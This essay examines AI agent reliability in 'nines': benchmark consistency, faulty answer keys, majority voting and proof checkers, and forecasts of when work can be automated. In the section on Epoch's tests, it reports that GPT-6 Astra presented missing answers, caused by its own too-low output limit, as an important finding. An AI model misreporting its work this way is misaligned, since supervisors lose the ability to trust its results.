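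The failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The newest models were not among those five, so the selection should affect their scores less, but models from the same company may well share weaknesses.

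Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. If the share is the same for the best models, eliminating visual errors would cut their failure rate by a factor of 3.7, or 0.6 of a nine.

Some of these visual errors may come from a lack of ability rather than inconsistency. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. With three tries at each, the best of eight models solved only 65.6% of them, and only 27.5% of those that involved counting. A model that fails three times in a row at counting objects most likely can't do it, so making it more consistent wouldn't help.

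### Work on patient records

Hospital work is much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to search a patient's electronic record, interpret what it finds, order tests or prescribe drugs, and write up its conclusions, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Physicians reviewed every task, and the researchers ran 12 models three times each.

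OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. If it had the same 46.3% chance of completing every task, it would have completed only 10% on all three.

Liu and colleagues also report a 57.4% chance of at least one success in three runs. This matches a formula that treats each task's success rate over three runs as its true rate, so that a task solved once in three counts as 0.70 of a success. A direct count over 100 tasks would have given a whole-number percentage. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 28 tasks three times, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never, so it solved 62 at least once.

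The 38 tasks GPT-5.5 never solved caused 114 of its 161 failed runs, or 71%. Greater consistency alone would not have brought it to its first nine, a 90% success rate. Even if it had succeeded every time on the 34 tasks with mixed results, its success rate would have risen only to 62%, an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 nines. METR's data on GPT-5 look similar. Three failed runs don't prove that an agent can't do a task, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time.

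The gap between the two scores is proportionally smaller for most of the better models. The table shows seven of the 12.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Second score as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 18% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 18% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 9% | 39% |
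| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 2% | 15% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro breaks the pattern with 50%, but that figure rests on just three tasks.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. Sometimes they described the correct order in the notes but never placed it. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and the average task has 6.7 checkpoints. If checkpoint failures are independent and every task has the average number, an agent that passes each checkpoint 89% of the time, or almost one nine, completes 46% of its tasks.

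Liu and colleagues compared the two models closely and concluded that they reason about medicine about equally well, but that GPT-5.5 does so more consistently. GPT-5.5 looked through more of the record, making 42 tool calls per task against the other model's 25, and was less likely to contradict the patient's chart. If they are right, much of GPT-5.5's higher score on single attempts comes from greater reliability, so it is hard to separate single-attempt performance from reliability even in principle.

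*CHI-Bench* (2026), another test of healthcare work, argues that success in all three attempts is the number that matters because an agent has to get every case right. But a hospital handles each case once, so the share of patients it fails depends on the single-attempt rate. GPT-5.5 failed more than half the cases on a single attempt. The all-three score is more useful for identifying which kinds of case an agent can take on.

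### Faulty tests

Errors in a test can also lower an agent's score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that completed every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 52%, or 0.3 of a nine. GPT-4o, which scored 35% on all 50 tasks in 2024, could have scored as high as 67% on the sound ones.

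When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, success rates rose significantly for every kind of model. Nearly all the agents also looked better at predicting their own success, since a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent whose correct answer is marked wrong all five times still scores as perfectly consistent.

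Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, has since corrected many of the benchmark's tasks. Faults in a benchmark can also inflate agents' scores. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed the results of one type of agent after its maintainers discovered that the examples these agents learned from included test questions.

Harder tests also have errors in their answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. A perfect physicist would therefore score about 84% on the 99 questions, or 0.8 of a nine. As with the mislabelled pictures in ImageNet, the score could not measure progress beyond that point.

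In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised 15 existing tests to remove bad questions, leaving 3,000 questions in what they call "platinum" benchmarks. If a test has no bad questions, any score below 100% means the model made real mistakes. Six of the tests cover mathematics, from a single addition or multiplication up to high school problems. A model's "reliability frontier" is the hardest of these six on which it makes no mistakes.

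This describes a model more usefully than its average score, because users can see which jobs they can hand over. But the tests have only 100 to 274 questions each. By the rule of three, a perfect score shows a failure rate below 3% on the smallest test and below 1.1% on the largest, so even a model that passes every question has not demonstrated two nines (99% reliability).

### Does reliability need separate work?

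Rabanser and colleagues think consistency should be measured separately from average accuracy. They concede that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that today's agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two models with the same average can behave very differently, and developers who look only at the average have no reason to fix the less predictable one. Pan and colleagues also argue that average accuracy measures capability, not reliability, and want developers to report how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and a well-judged decision to ask a human as a success.

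The other view is that reliability follows capability, with each task becoming dependable some time after a model first solves it. Steady progress could produce such a delay. Suppose each new generation multiplies an agent's odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

| Generation | One attempt | At least once in eight | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
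| 1 | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 91% | 100% | 47% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 92% |

By the third generation, the agent almost always solves the task at least once in eight tries, but it almost never solves it all eight times. A researcher comparing those two columns would find a very large reliability gap. Two generations later the gap has nearly closed, even though each generation brought the same improvement in the odds and nobody worked on reliability separately.

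A gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that reliability needs its own effort. A gap that persisted as models improved would be better evidence, but most of the results here suggest that it narrows. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, released about a month apart, the single-attempt score on PhysicianBench rose from 28% to 46%, while the all-three score more than doubled, from 13% to 28%. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a test of visual perception, also shows a reliability gap that narrows as models become more capable. However, Claude Opus 4.7, released two months after Opus 4.6, did no better on either PhysicianBench score.

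Some weaknesses seem to need targeted work. Models that solve difficult problems can still fail when someone rewords a request, and longer reasoning does little to improve their visual perception. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because companies trained for them, while consistency has not yet been a priority. If so, some gains in consistency may be easy to make. The companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

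Reliability on a given task probably follows capability for most kinds of work, with vision as the main exception. But all this evidence concerns the first two nines, so it offers little basis for predicting whether the third or fourth will be as easy to reach. To find out, researchers would have to run successive models on the same clean questions for several years. Humanity's First Exam could start such a record if Google keeps the questions unchanged, but with 136 families, even a perfect score would demonstrate only 1.7 nines.

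## Voting and proof checkers: reliable results from unreliable models

A company can make an unreliable agent more reliable without more training by running it several times on each step and keeping the answer that wins a vote, or by using another program to check the answer. With voting, a small language model completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. Under the right conditions, each further nine of reliability takes only a small, fixed number of extra answers. On many other tasks those conditions don't hold, and voting reinforces mistakes instead of removing them.

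### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero as disks were added. Even a model with six nines of reliability per move would have only a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk version, and it would need eight nines to have a 99% chance.

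In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move to a separate call to the model. The prompt contained a standard method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call.

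To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the whole run. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price. But GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had by far the lowest projected total, and using it saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service hosting it was less dependable. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because the run needed a million answers, or at least 3.1 million with three votes per step.

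Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The strict rules mainly helped by reducing the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been evenly spread, there should have been one or two such steps in the whole puzzle, but there were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting.

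The run finished without an error. The first few votes settled nearly every step, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. Some answers to that step gave an illegal move, based on mistaking the number at the wrong end of a list for the top disk on a peg. These answers wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the voting program counted them as two different answers. If the positions had been written the same way, the program would have combined those votes against the correct answer.

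### What a nine costs in votes

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers are identical. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The same is true of every such sequence, so when this number is small,

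failure rate ≈ ((1 − p)/p)^k

Each new answer raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per answer on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) answers.

For p = 0.9, the failure rate is 1/9^k. A 99% chance of finishing a million steps requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million per step. Since 9^8 is 43 million and 9^9 is 387 million, k has to be 9. This takes 9/0.8, or about 11, answers per step. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

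| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed for a million steps | Answers per step | Extra answers per further nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 17 | 34 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 | 28 |
| 51% | 461 | 23,000 | 2,900 |

Here each extra nine takes the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's version of the march of nines, but the amount is very small. A model with one nine needs about ten extra answers per step to gain the next seven. A task of a billion steps would need three more nines per step than a task of a million, or about four more answers per step. By contrast, an extra nine took about 46 times as much use in IBM's software and 1,700 times as many pictures for first-guess accuracy on ImageNet.

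Engineers pay only once to fix a fault, while a company that relies on voting pays for the extra answers every time it runs a job. If the company runs the job often enough, a better model may be cheaper than collecting more votes.

The idea of voting goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he showed that a machine can compute reliably with unreliable parts if it carries each signal on many lines and repeatedly takes majority votes, as long as the parts fail rarely enough.

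Voting with language models also requires somebody who knows how to split the task into small pieces. A model that is 99% reliable per step gets 100 steps in a row right 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only once in 23,000 attempts, so two long answers would hardly ever agree. The voting program must also detect when two answers are equivalent, which is easy for positions in a puzzle but hard for legal advice, where two good answers may share few sentences. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge equivalence, but that model would make mistakes too.

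The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. The prompt supplied the method, every step was alike, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues concede this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, not devise one. In a smaller experiment, models also voted on how to split a multiplication problem into parts. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit problems right.

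### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Improving the model also makes long tasks possible, and the gains are easy to underestimate. Under Ord's constant hazard, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tenfold increase would appear on a benchmark of short tasks as a gain of less than one percentage point.

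This assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the task, and they tested whether it does. They gave each model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 its total was right less than half the time.

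Part of the decline came from the models' own errors. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the next answer was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but even they got worse when it contained errors. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, mistakes included. This would make the hazard rate rise during a task, as Zhao's analysis suggested for some of METR's agents.

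Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They could also do far more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. If every addition carried the same risk of error, those results correspond to about 4.0 and 3.3 nines of reliability per addition.

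Other models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Meyerson and colleagues' system removed the history altogether, so GPT-4.1-mini never saw its earlier mistakes. Voting by itself helped much less. When Sinha and colleagues had a model vote on each turn without reasoning first, using as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have, accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below what reasoning achieved.

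Similar failures occur in tasks less artificial than keeping a running total. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks involved an agent building on its own earlier mistakes. These judgments are subjective because it is often unclear which step of a real task went wrong.

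### When most answers are wrong

The voting formula requires p to be above one half at every step, not just on average. At a step where 40% of answers are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, more votes make the outcome worse. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 2.5% of the time when it is nine.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps rows of red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but once there were 12 checkers on each side, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was to leave out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones.

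The researchers' method, also called LEAD, starts with an ordinary vote. If the answers disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD rejects plans that contradict the moves already made, then uses the remaining plans to vote on the disputed move. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle.

| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
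| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The same kind of voting handled a million moves in one puzzle but failed within 200 in another. Planning ahead helped because some steps are hard only from a particular starting point. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD needed four to five times as many tokens as voting. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent many of the shared copying errors.

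*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used published records of repeated runs and found that a model's attempts at the same problem are close to independent, but the chance of success varies from one problem to the next. Describing the limits of voting as a lack of independence, as people often do, can therefore mislead. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and it reaches that share within a few dozen votes.

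Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy 99% of steps and a 30% chance on the hard 1%, where its wrong answers agree. A single answer is wrong 10.6% of the time. With few votes, voting removes nearly all the errors on easy steps, but it gets nearly all the hard steps wrong, so the failure rate levels off at 1%. More votes can't add a third nine, much as common-cause failures limited AT&T's duplicated processors. A task of a million steps will almost certainly fail if even one of them is hard.

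Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In one extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions (0.8 nines), while the best single model was right on 90.5% (1.0 nines). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so anyone who could always recognize the right answer among theirs would reach 1.8 nines. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weak models counted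 as much as strong ones, but giving weak models less weight would not correct the answers to questions that nearly all the models got wrong.

One way to measure the loss is to work out how many independent votes a correlated group is worth. If the average correlation between the errors of n voters is ρ, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied this to models that grade other models' answers. Ten graders had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5. For the most accurate graders the correlation was 0.56, so no number of them would be worth even two. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have, close to the tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programs. The best results came from mixing these graders with open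 models, which supports Pushkin and Abbé's finding that different models struggle with different steps.

The same model can benefit from voting on one task and suffer on another. Meyerson and colleagues identified gpt-oss-20B as the best open model for their puzzle. But in *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), voting on whether altered mathematical solutions were valid lowered its score on one measure from 76% to 32%. The model usually applied a wrong rule, and voting removed the occasional answers that departed from it. Voting was more useful for another model, Qwen3-14B, after researchers trained it for the task.

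Disagreement among votes can still serve as a warning. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a 2026 benchmark of six ways to make model output more reliable, found that voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy; they only withheld doubtful records. As with Waymo's requests for remote help, whether this adds nines depends on what counts as a failure. If a system withholds 10% of records and 1% of the rest are wrong, it has two nines on the records it returns. But it has completed only 89% of the work correctly, which is less than one nine. A person has to do the withheld part. InfoQ recommends replacing the model with a fixed lookup wherever possible, and found that simple rule-based checks did better than paying for another model.

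### Exact checkers

If a program can recognize a correct answer, voting is unnecessary. The system can generate answers until one passes, so it needs only one correct answer. On a problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.6, a nine takes 2.5 attempts instead of the 28 that voting needs. At p = 0.01, where voting would normally choose a wrong answer, a nine takes 229 attempts. Failures are also visible, because the system returns no answer instead of a wrong one.

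Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. In Lean, the best known, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before, rejecting any proof with a gap. The reliability of an accepted proof therefore depends on the checker, and a less reliable author only takes longer to produce one.

This matters most for very long proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, takes up about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. If each page contains 20 steps, the proof has 300,000 steps, and authors who get 99.9% of steps right would make about 300 mistakes. A checker would reject a formal version until someone had fixed them all.

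A long proof also splits naturally into lemmas, or intermediate results, that the checker can test one at a time. The lemmas can be very different from one another, unlike the moves in the Towers of Hanoi. Because the checker rejects failed attempts, an author can still finish the proof even if most attempts fail.

With a checker, each further nine takes the same number of extra attempts on a single problem, but it takes more on a collection that includes problems the model rarely solves, because these come to dominate the failures. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). Solving 90% then takes nine attempts at each problem, 99% takes 99, and 99.9% takes 999. This is rising cost with a = 1, the same as for bugs in a long tail. Bay and Yearick derive a power law for a wider family of distributions,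 in which the exponent depends on how many very hard problems there are. Problems the model has no chance of solving stay unsolved however many attempts it makes.

Most work, such as a doctor's treatment plan, also lacks an exact checker. Bay and Yearick list the main exceptions as code that has tests, formal proofs, and numerical problems with a known answer. They note that a wrong program can still pass a limited set of tests.

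### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The usual danger is a statement that is accidentally too easy to prove. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negative values. If an author uses subtraction carelessly, the theorem can therefore be true for reasons unrelated to the original problem. An author can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows.

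This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. The formal statement takes a line or two and uses only basic arithmetic, so any mathematician can compare it with the original. The classification is harder to check, because its statement has to define every family of groups on the list as well as 26 exceptional groups. If one definition covered groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker than the one mathematicians meant. Somebody has to read those definitions, but that takes far less time than reading 15,000 pages of proof.

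The problem is worse outside mathematics, where there is often no agreed statement to prove. To get the same guarantee for its tax software, a company would first have to write the tax rules in a formal language. If it copied a rule wrongly, a proof that the program followed the formal rules would not reveal the mistake.

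## Forecasts of AI progress drawn from the claim

People who expect AI to take over work slowly often argue from the march of nines. If agents need many more nines and each takes a long time, an impressive demonstration is a poor guide to when people can leave the work to a machine. The results from 2026 partly support this argument, because agents still fail too often to work alone on most jobs. But reaching that point would take ten years only if agents improved more slowly than they have recently, and supervised agents have already spread faster than the argument suggests.

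### The waiting time

Suppose a job requires N nines, AI systems have M nines at it now, and each further nine takes a time T. Companies can then leave the job to AI after a wait of

(N − M) × T

The forecast of gradual change depends on jobs having different waiting times. If every job were three nines short and T were the same for all of them, they would all become automatable at the same time. If some jobs are one nine short and others five, and each nine takes two years, the change will be spread over eight years. A striking demonstration shows only that M is around one, so it isn't a reason to expect any of those dates sooner.

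If an agent handles a shop's refund requests with one nine of reliability and the owner wants four nines before leaving it unattended, the wait at 20 months per nine is 3 × 20 = 60 months, or five years. The table shows how the wait changes with N and T. The six-month estimate, for a single repetitive task, follows from Zhao's analysis. The 12- and 20-month figures come from METR's trend, and 30 months is the slower of Karpathy's two figures for Tesla.

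| Nines required | 6 months per nine | 12 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 3 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 8.3 years | 12.5 years |

Required nines differ by job. A draft that a person will review needs fewer of them than an action nobody checks.

A forecast of how long each nine takes depends on which field the forecaster takes the rate of progress from. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubles about 0.6 times a year. If the failure rate halves with each doubling, a nine takes 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years. That is three to five times as long as METR's trend implies for software tasks.

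T may also change from one nine to the next. If the shop's first extra nine takes 20 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, the wait falls from 60 months to 44. If each takes 30% longer, it rises to 80. So the formula can't rule out a sudden acceleration, because anyone who uses a constant T has already assumed there won't be one.

### Karpathy's decade and Patel's objections

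Karpathy based his own forecast on experience and intuition, not on this calculation. He told Patel that this would be the "decade of agents" in response to a prediction he disliked, that 2025 would be the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and he thought the agents of October 2025 lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years and not one or 50, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail, and said a decade was what it felt like on average. He brought up the march of nines later, to reinforce his view. His forecast happens to match the calculation, since four more nines at 30 months each take ten years.

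Karpathy thinks production software is at least as unforgiving of mistakes as driving, because a mistake can do almost unlimited damage. By Patel's estimate, a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or seven years, but an agent that writes code all the time does seven years' worth of work much sooner. A thousand agents working at a human pace would do it in two and a half days.

N depends on whether a company limits disasters per year or per line of code. If it will accept one disaster every seven years no matter how much code its agents write, a thousand times as much code requires three more nines. If it will accept as many disasters per line of code as human programmers cause, N stays the same.

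Patel offered three reasons why other kinds of work might not take as long as driving. One was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which general models now have from the start. Moving such a model into a new job would then be like moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but not a ten-year task. Karpathy agreed that the models are more general but doubted how much they provide without extra work, since they still make many mistakes. Later evidence partly supports him on perception, since most wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were visual errors.

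Patel also pointed out that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, while most office work can wait. Karpathy roughly agreed, although a service with huge numbers of users also has to answer reasonably fast. An office agent can also use the extra time to add reliability directly, for example by taking several votes on a difficult step, which a car can't do before braking.

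Patel's remaining point was that running another copy of a model costs very little compared with building another car. Karpathy agreed and said he would expect much faster adoption of anything purely digital. The formula leaves out adoption, because it ends when a system is reliable enough to use. Waymo's slow expansion began at that point, but software companies could get through the same stage quickly. Karpathy still expected delays from law, insurance and public attitudes, and wondered what the equivalent would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

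### Mowshowitz's criticism

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a decade seems "like an eternity" to wait for useful agents. He finds that timeline less strange if Karpathy meant AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person. Mowshowitz thought people might begin getting a lot of value from agents in many kinds of work in 2026, with much bigger effects in 2027 and again in 2028.

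Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy mainly about T. Karpathy expects future progress to resemble past progress, partly because he thinks AI has to improve in many respects at once, so the slowest improvement limits the overall pace. Mowshowitz replies that developers can make up for a weakness in one area by putting more into the others. He also argues that AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more as it improves, so the ten years after 2025 should bring far more change than the ten years before.

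The evidence on this is mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that some parts of AI research are being automated but that the research as a whole has not accelerated significantly. If METR's factor applied to reliability too, the shop's five-year wait would shrink to about two years and eight months.

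Mowshowitz also disputes that slow progress would mean small effects. Ten years is not long, and a long wait for each job would delay the effects of automation without making them smaller. Karpathy expects growth in automation to become "extremely vertical", yet thinks the economy will keep growing at about 2% a year. Mowshowitz can't see how both could be true.

Karpathy's caution has held up better on driving, however. Mowshowitz wrote that Waymo works great and that the economics would follow. He noted that its weekly rides had risen from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and cited a projection of perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, so growth seems to have been much slower than projected.

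Companies can also use AI before it reaches all N nines. Karpathy suggested in the interview that AI will often do 80% of the work in a job such as answering calls and pass the other 20% to people. Like Waymo's requests for remote help, passing calls to people adds nines immediately if the AI can tell which calls it is likely to get wrong, but it saves less labour than full automation would.

After the interview, Karpathy posted that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at San Francisco parties, but still optimistic compared with those of AI sceptics. Mowshowitz points out that this means the partygoers expected AI to match people at every job within one or two years. The one-year period ended in October 2026, and AI had not matched people at every job by then.

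### Agents at work in 2026

Patel has moved further from Karpathy's view. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But mathematicians have proof checkers, so that progress is weaker evidence about jobs where answers are harder to check.

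OpenAI set itself the goal of building a research intern much like Karpathy's. In September 2026, 11 months after the interview, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached it. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and judge the results, so the intern doesn't need as many nines as an unattended researcher would.

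AI can take over supervised work very quickly. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it may be too high, but even half that increase in six months would be fast. This is compatible with the march of nines because a supervisor can catch mistakes, so the forecast of slow change applies mainly to unsupervised work.

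In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

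One of the failures would be hard for a careless supervisor to notice. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart it had to design in Epoch's style. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment.

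Hong and colleagues point out that a model that meets 65% of the requirements isn't necessarily 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be harder. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. The model would complete the whole task about once in 74 attempts. To complete it 90% of the time, the model would need about a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, or about one and a half more nines per requirement.

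Epoch removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. "Most of the time" probably means about one nine (90%) at most, which is enough when somebody checks the chart before using it. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the best models will always fail the remaining ones, however much work they have taken over.

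The next generation of models did not pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. METR found similar weaknesses when it added tasks requiring judgment to its November 2026 update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

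M varies widely even within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, or 0.7 of a nine, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, or 0.1 of a nine. Differences this large within one company's research work support the forecast that jobs will become automatable at different times.

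### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend start from too high a value of M. He uses data from Google's safety report and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which describe how agents perform on the companies' internal work. He compares this performance with METR-style horizons that he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

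For the best models of September 2026, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When he uses the same models for both horizons, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

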